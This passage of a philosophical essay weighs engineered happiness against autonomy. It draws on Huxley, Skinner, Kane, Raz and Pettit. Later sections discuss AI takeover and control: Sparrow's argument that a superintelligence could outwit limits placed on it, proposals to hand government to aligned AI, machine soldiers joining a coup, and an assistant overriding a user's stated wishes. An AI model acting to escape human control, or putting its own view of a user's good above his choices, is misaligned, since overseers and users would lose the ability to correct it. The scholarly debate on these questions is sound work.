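The main objector is John, known as the Savage, who grew up reading Shakespeare on a reservation in New Mexico. After his mother dies in London, sedated with soma, he throws a hospital's supply of the drug out of a window, and the police calm the riot that follows with soma vapour and a soothing recorded speech. They take him to Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, who has also read Shakespeare and argues well. Mond says that the world gave up art, free science and religion for comfort and stability. John answers that he wants God, poetry, real danger and sin. When Mond tells him that he is claiming "the right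 to be unhappy", along with the right to grow old, go hungry and get cancer, John says that he claims them all.

Mond sends Bernard and a friend to islands, where the State puts people who have become too individual to fit in. He almost envies them, because as a young physicist he faced the same exile and chose to serve other people's happiness instead. He won't let John join them because he wants to continue the experiment. John retreats to a lighthouse in Surrey, where sightseers hound him, and he hangs himself.

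As an argument against engineered happiness, Brave New World is weaker than its reputation suggests. Much of what repels readers, such as the castes and the electric shocks, is crude engineering that better methods could make unnecessary. An essay in The New Atlantis for the book's seventy-fifth anniversary used the phrase "joyless joy" for what people fear from such a society, but a hedonist would also object to joy that was really joyless. John's objections don't settle the question either, because he grew up elsewhere and wasn't conditioned to want this life. Lenina is the harder case because her conditioning mostly worked.

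Mond does not rely on conditioning alone. He also bans a clever biology paper because it might lead some of the higher castes to stop believing that happiness is the highest good. A machine society would be more thoroughly engineered than Huxley's if nobody in it would find the paper interesting, so that nobody needed to ban it.

### Walden Two

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought a planned society could be kind. His novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a rural community of about a thousand people who work around four hours a day, eat well, make music and raise their children together. The founder, T. E. Frazier, relies on rewards. Children of three or four get a lollipop in the morning and may eat it later if they haven't licked it. They learn to put it out of sight and think about something else.

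Frazier is just as careful about jealousy. He says a planner must make sure a destructive emotion has no further use before training it out. In his view, jealousy gives people in a competitive world the energy to attack whatever frustrates them, but in Walden Two nobody can solve a problem by attacking someone else.

Castle, a visiting philosopher, accuses Frazier of despotism. According to SparkNotes, Castle says that if he had a complete science of behaviour, he would throw it away rather than compromise human freedom. Frazier answers that people have always been controlled by outside forces, including chance events in childhood, advertising, religion and government. In his view, the only real freedom is freedom from punishment and oppression, and by that standard he thinks his members are the freest people on earth, because they do what they want. He sees no value in elections. In a passage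 that Education Week (1990) reprinted, he calls the majority despots and asks for "government for the benefit of all".

When the argument ends, Frazier leads Castle out among the members, who are chatting and playing music, and asks him to repeat what he was saying about despotism. Castle is embarrassed, but the members' contentment doesn't refute him, because he never denied it.

Skinner defended much the same view under his own name. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 16* (2020) quotes his remark that a person feels free when he does the things he wants to do, followed by the question, "But why does he want to do them?" In Walden Two, Frazier has arranged what the members want.

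### Control that nobody feels

In *Free Will*, the American philosopher Robert Kane uses both novels to distinguish two kinds of freedom. Surface freedom is the ability to do what one wants, for example to buy, travel and read as one likes. The deeper kind is power over what one wants. The members of Frazier's community have a great deal of surface freedom but have lost the deeper kind.

In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), Kane called Frazier's method covert non-constraining control. Constraining control uses force or threats to make people act against their will, and they notice it. Covert non-constraining control shapes what people want, so they meet no obstacle and don't feel controlled. Philosophers more often imagine an evil neuroscientist, but Murray and Lombrozo (2017) note that Kane uses Skinner's villagers. His example is gentler and much closer to an ordinary upbringing.

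In a second essay with the same main title, Kane's definition of free will requires people to be the final source of at least some of their purposes. He imagines a world in which God has fixed everyone's motives in advance but left some accidents to chance. A golfer there may miss an easy putt and an assassin may hit the wrong man, so events could have gone otherwise, but nobody could have wanted anything different. The machine society would resemble this world, with a network of sensors and software in place of God.

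Kane thinks people's wants can be their own without being chosen anew each time. When Martin Luther broke with Rome, he reportedly said that he could do no other, and Kane accepts that this may have been literally true. Luther's stand was still his own if his character had been formed by earlier struggles that could have gone either way. In Kane's example of such a struggle, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping out of conscience and going on out of ambition, and she settles which motive prevails by deciding. A machine that maximised happiness would spare its residents most such moments, because being torn is unpleasant, and they would then have characters they had done nothing to form.

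The weakness of this analysis is that Kane thinks these choices are free only if the past does not completely determine them. If it does, nobody passes his test, and the machine takes no freedom away. Skinner argued similarly that science would show the choosing self to be an illusion. In a review available at chomsky.info (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what Skinner's science had discovered from what Skinner asserted it must one day discover, and he attributed much of the alarm about Skinner to the assertions. That is a fair reply to Skinner, but liberals shouldn't have to know whether the brain is deterministic before they can object to Frazier.

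In *What's Wrong with Walden Two?*, Tabensky (2009) draws a different lesson from the novel, arguing that a properly lived human life must stay vulnerable to unforeseeable reversals, whether or not determinism is true. But a hedonist will ask why such reversals are good.

### Is the want her own?

Suppose Nora, who is thirty, grew up in a machine-run society fully engineered for happiness. She tends an orchard in the mornings and plays the viola in the evenings with friends whom the system seated next to her at school. She has never been bored for more than an afternoon. If a visitor asked whether she would change anything, she would think about it honestly and say no.

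Under Harry Frankfurt's test, from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to be the one that moves her. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving did not move him, while a willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Nora easily passes this test. Frankfurt accepted results like this, and held that even someone given a whole new character by a manipulator could be responsible for acting on it. He reasoned that nobody chooses where her character comes from, so wholeheartedness is the most anyone can ask. But a machine that can give people desires can also make them approve of those desires, and then they would pass the test too.

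John Christman's test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) is whether a person resisted the process that gave her a desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention to it. She must be able to judge this without deceiving herself, and the process must not have damaged her ability to reflect. Suppose Nora laughs and says she was lucky when the visitor tells her that the system lifted her mood whenever she practised the viola as a child, and steered her away from a boy who would have made her restless.

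Whether Nora's laughter counts depends on what the machine has done to her judgement. Lenina would fail, because she can't follow the question. If Nora is one of the happy sages, has read Mill and Huxley and still laughs, she may pass. One could object that the machine gave her this relaxed attitude too, but then one would have to ask how she regards the origin of that attitude, and so on without end. Christman's condition about reflection avoids the regress by testing whether she would recognise a good reason to resent her upbringing if there were one. A system built to make her happy would usually have weakened that ability, since finding such a reason would upset her. Still, a few sages might keep it, and under Christman's test we would have no reason to say that their wants are not their own.

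*Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) examines a related group of views, on which it matters whether a person acquired her values in a way that bypassed her capacity to assess and revise them. These views don't require a manipulator, so they are useful if the system developed without a planner. They are harder to apply to childhood, because a two-year-old has hardly any such capacity to bypass, and she gets her first values in much the same way whether her parents are liberals or the system is in charge. To tell the two upbringings apart, one has to ask what happened later, when she was old enough to reconsider those values.

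The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who criticised Conly) argued in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that nothing makes a person's life more successful unless she endorses it. If a man thinks prayer worthless, the state does not improve his life by forcing him to pray. Dworkin saw that a state might then try to produce the endorsement. He accepted that a child whose parents made her practise music may come to endorse it genuinely. But he held that people's endorsement does not count if the method used to win them over weakens their ability to think critically about the change.

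On this view, Nora's approval is no evidence that the machine has done her good, and her music and friendships may have added little to the success of her life. That seems harsh, but Dworkin could soften it, since he distinguished enjoying one's experiences from making a success of one's life and can accept that Nora enjoys her evenings. His argument still threatens the builders more than the other tests do, because it reduces the benefit itself, while the others concern only whether Nora is free. The accountant's sister will reject his premise. A newborn baby benefits from warmth without endorsing anything, and she thinks adults are no different.

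### Sour grapes and small mercies

People's preferences can also adapt to their circumstances without anyone manipulating them. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by unconsciously adjusting what she wants to what she can get. A Stoic, by contrast, deliberately trains himself to want less.

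Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning, and suggested a way to tell them apart. Suppose a man from the city moves to a village and comes to prefer it. If he then moves back and prefers the city again, he had only adapted to the village, but if he goes on missing it, he has learned something. Nora could take the same test by living outside the machine for a few years, long enough to get used to life there, and then saying which life she preferred. But the machine society has no outside, so nobody there can run the test, and we can't tell whether Nora's contentment comes from adaptation or learning.

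The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with how adaptation affects measures of welfare. As Frischmann and Selinger summarise his argument, a very poor person may be happy because she has adapted to her condition, but society is still obliged to reduce poverty and widen her children's opportunities. Sen's evidence included a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learned to expect little.

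Sen's argument works against happiness produced by lowering people's expectations. It needs a standard besides satisfaction, and for the widows that standard could be health, which a doctor could have checked. Nora is healthy, well fed and well read, and lacks only the ability to live in some other way. We can count that as a deprivation only if we already think this ability matters, as Sen did. The argument from adaptive preferences therefore can't establish the value of freedom for someone in her position.

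### Liberals were shaped too

A defender of the machine can make the same argument against the accountant. He learned from his parents, his school and the novels he read to value choosing for himself, and nobody asked for his consent. If Nora's upbringing discredits her approval of the machine, his upbringing seems to discredit his disapproval.

Frischmann and Selinger raise this objection themselves and answer, "This is true," but they say it neither undermines their inquiry nor makes its questions any easier to answer. They are right that a belief can be sound whatever its origin, but that applies equally to Nora's belief, so their reply favours neither side. They also urge people to ask these questions now, while it is still possible to recognise and evaluate the path society is on. This assumes that people today can judge the matter better than Nora could, and to support that assumption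 they would need to identify some difference between the two upbringings.

Skinner thought Walden Two differed from a village shaped by custom only in being planned, and that this counted in his favour. Gerald Dworkin's chapter *Behavior control and design* (2012) opens with Skinner's complaint that critics find nothing wrong with Walden Two except that somebody "planned it that way". They would have admired the same village if slow custom had produced it and they had found it in a remote corner of the world.

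Planning does make a difference, though, if the planners keep watching. Suppose a girl takes an interest in the stars in a village where nobody else cares about them. Her neighbours' indifference may discourage her, but it does not grow stronger when she persists. A system designed to make her interest fade would detect her persistence and try other methods until one worked. Custom is ignorant and neglectful enough to have left many people room to become themselves. The objection to the machine therefore doesn't require that anybody's wants be free of influence. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who dismissed such freedom as a fantasy and called autonomy "an ongoing process". Autonomy then depends on what people can later do with the values they started with.

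Joel Feinberg gave this idea its best-known form in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that some of a child's rights are held in trust until she is old enough to exercise them. A two-month-old baby cannot yet exercise her right to walk down the street, but an adult who cut off her legs would already have violated it. Parents or the state can likewise violate her right to choose her own life long before she is able to choose, by making sure that she never gains that ability.

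No upbringing can keep every future open, since a girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably not also become a gymnast. Feinberg also saw a puzzle in the idea of self-determination, because the self that is supposed to choose is partly the parents' work. He answered that a child has some inclinations from the start and contributes more to her own formation each year, so there is no single moment when a finished self takes over. The system might well respond to Nora's inclinations, and that may be why she has an orchard. But it would have no reason to give her more control as she got older, unless that made her happier.

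The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) that this ability is worth having because people want to lead a good life, which may not be the life they currently believe to be good. They therefore need both to live by their own convictions and to be able to question them. His argument does not treat choice as valuable for its own sake. Nora loses something by being unable to question the orchard only if it isn't the best life for her, because then she will never find out.

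Liberal societies only partly meet this standard. Many of their schools spend little time on the best arguments against liberalism, and many people keep the religion, or lack of one, they grew up with for life. The difference from the machine society is a matter of degree, but one can check it by asking whether people can hear someone sincerely argue against what they were taught, and whether any of them ever act on those arguments.

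Walden Two does badly on the first question. Members may examine the evidence for a rule of the community's code and appeal to the planners against it, but another rule forbids them to argue about the code with other members. The machine society could do much better by keeping every critic of hedonism in its libraries, yet still fail on the second question. If a billion people read those books and none ever changed course, access to the books would not have kept the question open. The sister may reply that arguments for a flat earth also move nobody, and that this is no sign of manipulation. But plenty of thoughtful people outside the machine find the case against hedonism convincing, so weak arguments would not explain unanimity inside it.

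### Is autonomy a compulsory good?

Teaching every child to question her upbringing has a drawback. A girl who has learned to weigh her grandmother's faith against the alternatives can still believe, but she can't have the faith of someone to whom doubt never occurred. Her grandmother might say that liberals, too, impose an idea of the good, which they call autonomy.

Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, accepted much of this. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that governments should promote autonomy because it is part of a good life, at least in modern societies. Autonomy requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show that being able to choose is not enough, Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with just enough food to stay alive. The man can decide when to eat, when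 to sleep and which ear to scratch, but these choices don't give him control over his life.

Nora has far better options than the man in the pit, but she lacks independence, because the system formed her preferences. Raz can therefore say that the machine society deprives her of part of a good life even if she never complains. This is the most far-reaching version of the charge. It also gives up neutrality, since Raz and the builders would both be asking the state to promote a view of the good life and would disagree only about which view.

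Raz thought that nobody can do well without autonomy in a society that leaves work, marriage and home to individual choice. He allowed that people in other kinds of society could live well without much of it. Nora's society is one of these other kinds, so his argument is a stronger objection to building the machine where people now depend on their autonomy than to keeping it once they no longer do.

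Political liberals avoid basing their case on the claim that autonomy is part of a good life. Charles Larmore argued in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987) that the ideals of Kant and Mill are controversial, because many reasonable people put tradition and belonging above independence. He based liberalism on equal respect. In his view, someone who forces a rule on others without reasons they could accept treats them as objects to move around rather than people who can think. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), objected even to state subsidies for worthwhile pursuits, arguing that a state offering them usually presumes its citizens can't be trusted to run their own lives well.

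For Larmore and Quong, the builders wrong everyone who reasonably rejects the machine on the day it starts, even if a freely chosen life is no better than an engineered one. Nora is a problem for this view because nobody in her day rejects the machine. Quong can answer that legitimacy depends on what citizens could accept if they regarded one another as free and equal, whatever the actual population thinks. Political liberals can add that a citizen must be able to revise her conception of the good. Rawls wanted schools to teach all children their rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime, and the machine society would have to make such lessons more than a formality. On this version of the argument, the society wrongs Nora by never letting her become a free citizen, whether or not her life is worse for it.

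Critics doubt that the two versions differ much in practice, because a child who learns that she may leave her church is likely to wonder whether she should. Rawls conceded that civic education might have such effects and accepted them with regret.

Frischmann and Selinger draw on both versions. They appeal to pluralism and call different views of the good life justifiable, which fits political liberalism. But they also write that free will and agency matter "above and beyond" how they affect people's feelings, and that a fully engineered world would lose much of what is important about being human. Those are claims about what makes a life good. Frischmann and Selinger need claims of this kind for the hardest case, in which nobody disagrees, because an appeal to disagreement then gives little reason to object.

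Some communities can oppose the machine without valuing autonomy. An Amish farmer in Pennsylvania may think obeying God is better than choosing among ways of life, and he takes his children out of school at fourteen. He can object that the machine serves a false end and would stop his people from living as God wants. He can also agree with Locke that no ruler should have power over other people's faith. But he can't easily complain that the machine shapes children to want the lives they will lead, because he hopes to do the same with his own. Even so, his church baptises only adults, who must ask for baptism and may refuse it.

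## Is the fault in the goal of happiness or in rule by machines?

The Amish farmer thinks the machine serves a false end, and he would object just as strongly to a human government that pursued the same end. Someone else might be content to live for happiness but hate having a machine in charge. Frischmann and Selinger's scenario combines engineered happiness with rule by smart technology, so people who dislike it may not know which of the two they dislike. Changing one at a time helps them find out.

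### Four governments for one town

Suppose the accountant's town could have any of four governments, all extremely competent:

- A human governor imposes happiness. She studies what people enjoy, arranges their work and company to match, and keeps the accountant at his office because he can be as happy there as in a monastery, at less cost.
- A machine imposes happiness by the same methods.
- A machine helps each resident pursue whatever ends that resident chooses, and stops people only from harming one another. It finds the accountant a monastery that will take him.
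- A human governor gives the same help and enforces the same limits.

A government that imposes happiness violates the ideal of self-chosen ends whether people or machines run it. The accountant stays at the office in either case, and it makes little difference to him who kept him there. It also matters little that the imposed end is happiness. A governor who made everyone a scholar would take away the same choice, and she would wrong the accountant's pleasure-loving sister as well. Happiness differs from other imposed ends mainly in its effect on resentment. Because resentment is unpleasant, a ruler who consistently pursued happiness would remove it too, while one who pursued scholarship could leave people resentful.

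The kind of ruler affects how far a goal can be imposed on people. A human governor needs thousands of officials, who get tired, take bribes and feel sorry for people. Even in Huxley's World State, the Controller keeps forbidden books in his safe. A machine could rule without officials, which would make the goal it imposed much harder to escape.

The two helpful governments hardly interfere with anyone, so their residents have plenty of negative liberty. But as described, either ruler could close the monastery next year.

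### The slave with a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that this possibility already makes people unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived a tradition, going back to Rome, that defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not it does. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever holds it to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects.

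The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives him an order and lets him marry, trade and worship as he likes. Nobody interferes with him, so he is free if freedom means only the absence of actual interference. Pettit says he is not free, because the master could sell him tomorrow. The slave knows this, so he watches his master's moods and laughs at his jokes. Pettit's "eyeball test" is that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

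The theory also allows interference without domination. A tax takes people's money whether they like it or not, but it need not make them less free if they can challenge it and vote out the government that imposed it. By this standard, residents are free under a helpful governor whom they can dismiss, but not under one who rules for life.

A defender of negative liberty can reply that the kind master is a problem only because he might turn cruel. If the chance of that is 2 per cent each year, the chance that he stays kind for forty years is only about 45 per cent. Someone who wants to plan a life around an end of his own has good reason to mind that risk, whether or not he accepts Pettit's theory. The two theories lead to different conclusions only when there is no risk. Pettit would still count the slave as unfree because he has a master, while a theory based on risk would give no grounds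 for complaint.

### Could a friendly superintelligence be a master?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's theory to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if computers took control, people would survive only if the computers let them and might, with luck, become their pets. Many researchers have responded by asking how to make a superintelligent AI friendly. Sparrow argues that a friendly one would still leave people unfree. A dog with a kind owner may go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

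Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only in people's interests, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest how it is used and make their objections count, in the last resort by overthrowing whoever holds it. He accepts that people can use AI as a tool for ends they have chosen. But a superintelligence could, by definition, outwit their attempts to limit it, so they would depend on its goodwill.

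Sparrow admits that a machine guaranteed never to want to harm anyone would push republican intuitions to their limits. He says people would still be subject to the machine's will if it could harm them whenever it wanted to, and that freedom would require a design that made such a wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also points out that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might drift away from their own. This danger should worry even someone who thinks that a master incapable of malice is not really a master.

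Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. If he is right, rule by machines can be wrong even when the machine imposes no goal on anyone. But his argument applies equally to a human governor whom nobody can remove. It does not apply to a machine that residents could switch off and live without, so the problem is power that people cannot check.

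The argument also fits Frischmann and Selinger's machine less well than it might seem. Pettit held that only agents, individual or group, can dominate, and software that optimises for a goal people have given it may not be an agent. If its managers can change the goal, they are the masters. If nobody can change it, people still cannot choose their ends, but there may be no master. Imposition can likewise occur without a planner. Domination therefore can't be all that is wrong with the machine society.

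Some philosophers think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that enough people acting together could always overpower any individual, or the state that protects him. If the mere ability to interfere with people makes them unfree, everyone is unfree everywhere. A republican can answer that some of these alliances are too unlikely to matter, but then the risk of interference becomes relevant again.

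### The state as a service

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued the opposite in October 2026. He separates two views that critics often conflate. One is that AIs should succeed humans and override their interests, which he condemns. The other is that human interests come first, but that AIs in positions of control might serve them well if they are "aligned", by which he means that they reliably act for the people they serve.

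Alexander argues that, for a liberal, the state exists to help individuals fulfil their own goals by providing services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people do, a city should use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects the idea of robot legislators seems strange because people hold a nationalist picture of government, in which a leader's task is to be one of their own kind and stand at the top.

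Alexander ranks five proposals from weakest to strongest. The weakest, which he calls Kemalist AI, would make machine soldiers loyal to democracy itself. Officials who would like to be tyrants can't get away with it today, because they need workers and soldiers who believe in democracy. Once machines do both jobs, whoever commands the machines needs nobody else. Splitting the command between a president, the speaker of a parliament and the generals would not help much, because they could conspire. Alexander grants that making the machines loyal to democracy is already a kind of handover.

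The next proposal is Alexander's imagined presidential election, in which a perfectly aligned AI runs against four human politicians. The AI cannot lie, has no desires of its own, consults wiser people where it is weak, and holds opinions closer to the voter's than any rival does. Alexander asks what reason the voter would have to reject it, and complains that people tend to answer by assuming it must secretly be evil.

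A third proposal gives each citizen an AI representative, which learns his political views and votes as he would if he were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating. He can override it on any issue. Alexander has also written about a far more sweeping idea, an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), a hostile response, he thinks people would need to give such an AI only one instruction: "Please arrange the universe as you see fit."

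These ideas differ a good deal in how much they leave to individuals. The representative takes its ends from one citizen, who can overrule it, so it comes closest to the ideal of self-chosen ends. An elected AI would have to face voters again if it kept holding elections. An AI that arranged the universe as it saw fit might well let people choose their own ends, but only because it had decided that they should.

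Alexander would probably answer Sparrow that soldiers could already seize power in most countries, and citizens consider themselves free because the soldiers don't want to. If that is good enough, machine soldiers with firmer principles should be better. He could add that people who rejected aligned machines would still have masters, possibly a few humans who commanded machine armies.

The comparison with soldiers overlooks that soldiers are different people, which makes a coup harder. Suppose a coup needs five brigades, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of joining. If they decide independently, all five will join only once in 100,000 attempts. Five brigades of identical machines would share any design flaw, so if one joined, all would. Even if the machines were ten times less likely to join than the soldiers, the coup would succeed once in 100 attempts.

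His other answer is harder to rebut, since Sparrow's remedy works only if everyone stops. Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects handover, takes a similar position in *Being Against Handoverism*. He argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI.

Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have publicly defended human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and the news site Axios stood by Mills's report. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei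 distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car.

In Alexander's view, that distinction matters less because governing is just another task. But a passenger tells the car where to go, whereas a government also has to settle conflicts between people who want to go to different places. No one person's instructions can determine how it should do that.

### What a very capable planner would lack

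A machine that helped people pursue their own ends would need to know what those ends were. Goldstein and Salib think this is a reason to keep markets even when AI is very capable. In their account, markets aggregate dispersed knowledge by combining what millions of people know into prices, and computers may learn to do this without markets. But markets also elicit that knowledge, by offering people goods at various prices and letting them choose.

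Hayek stressed that much of this knowledge is tacit. The accountant might be unable to say how much he values quiet until he has to choose between a cheap flat over a bar and a more expensive one in a side street. Goldstein and Salib also consider Hayek's stronger claim that such information does not exist until someone faces the choice. If so, even a perfect scan of the accountant's brain the day before would not contain it, though a good enough model of him might still predict his choice.

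They then doubt that even a superintelligent planner with all the information it needs and the goal of maximising social welfare could beat the market, because of two theorems in welfare economics. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach such an allocation, and one-off transfers of wealth can lead them to any other efficient allocation that society prefers. The planner could at best reach the same result more cheaply.

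Real markets do not meet those conditions, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. Monopolies overcharge, and factories pollute the air of people who never bought anything from them. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to ease some of these problems by making bargains easier to reach and enforce. But AI would presumably make planning easier too, so the theorems do less to settle the matter than they seem to.

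The theorems also measure welfare by what people prefer, whereas hedonists, as Goldstein and Salib point out, care about how much pleasure people get. In a market, a man can buy a cigarette that he prefers and will regret. The accountant's sister can therefore agree that no planner would serve people's preferences better than an ideal market, and still expect a planner to make them happier. The argument supports markets only for someone who already thinks that people's own ends should count. Even then, a market serves whatever preferences people have, including any that a machine has given them.

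### Removing a ruler who makes mistakes

Goldstein and Salib concede that one argument for democracy, that majorities judge better than individuals, may weaken as technology improves. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two policies, and they judge independently, a majority of three will be right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Pooling judgements adds a lot when individuals are unreliable, but very little if a machine is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and nothing if every voter asks the same machine.

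They put more weight on correcting errors. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Voters can do this without knowing which policy is best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, because societies will face a wider range of possible paths and be less sure which policies are right. Without elections, a ruler who lived for centuries could also keep a bad policy in place for that long.

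Someone who, like Singer, treats democracy as a means could say that a machine that hardly ever erred would not need removing. But people would need some way to find out that it hardly ever erred, and being able to dismiss it is part of how they would test that. Voters can correct only the mistakes they notice, however. The accountant would notice if a helpful machine closed the monastery, but under a machine that imposed happiness he would feel fine. Elections therefore protect people much better against a bad helper than against a ruler who manages how they feel. In this respect, the goal of happiness makes rule by machines more dangerous.

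The argument also shows why people should want the power to remove a machine, but it doesn't show that they would have it. Goldstein and Salib consider the fear that states will use AI to make human resistance impossible. They reply that the AIs may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with the leaders who deploy them. That might restrain a human tyrant, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who fears the machines themselves. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's hope for machine soldiers whose loyalty never wavers.

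### When may a helper refuse?

Even a machine designed only to help has to decide which of a person's wishes to follow. Suppose the accountant has become a monk and has told his AI assistant that he means to persevere. On a freezing morning in his second winter, he asks it to book him a train home.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, discuss such systems in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare a good system to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to him. They think it should, when necessary, resist short-term preferences that conflict with the user's stated long-term goals. They call this "consented guidance" if the user has authorised it, and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else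 defines the user's goals or enforces them on his behalf.

By this standard, the assistant may remind the monk of what he said and, if he agreed to it beforehand, make him wait until evening. Mill would not have objected to the reminder. If the monk still wants the train that evening, the assistant should book the ticket, because he may have changed his mind about the monastery rather than had a moment of weakness. An assistant that always favoured the older goal would keep him there as firmly as the governor kept him at his office.

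Laukkonen and colleagues also ask, but do not answer, what should happen when the goals are only implied, or when the system's assessment of someone's flourishing contradicts what he says he wants. Berlin's warning about the "real" self applies here, because an assistant that acts on goals the monk never stated does so without his authority. A machine built to serve people's own ends could in this way start imposing ends on them, without anyone deciding to change its purpose.

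They are equally cautious about who may define flourishing. They describe theories that identify it with pleasure, getting what one wants, a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, or the exercise of virtue, and they decline to pick one. They warn that a system trained to maximise a single measure such as happiness could distort the lives it was meant to improve, since a good life may include struggle and even suffering. They ask whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to decide, and by what procedure.

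They don't settle this, but they clearly lean towards many centres of oversight, with individuals and communities adapting AI to their own values. In one trial they cite, about a thousand people helped draft principles that Anthropic then used to train a model. At the other extreme, Chinese law requires generative AI to conform to the Communist Party's "core socialist values".

Having many centres helps little when a community and its members disagree. The young mother in Okin's example might receive an assistant that her elders had adapted to their idea of a good wife. It would support her flourishing as they understood it, and make it harder for her to imagine leaving. Letting her choose a different assistant would protect her better, but her elders would then lose some control over their own way of life. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that such choices are unavoidable and side with values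 that leave room for liberty and pluralism.

They also suggest judging an assistant partly by whether it builds the skills people need to manage without it. A system that maximised pleasure would teach those skills only if people enjoyed having them, whereas there would be a stronger reason for a system that served people's own ends to teach them. The young mother cannot seriously consider leaving until she knows how to live elsewhere.
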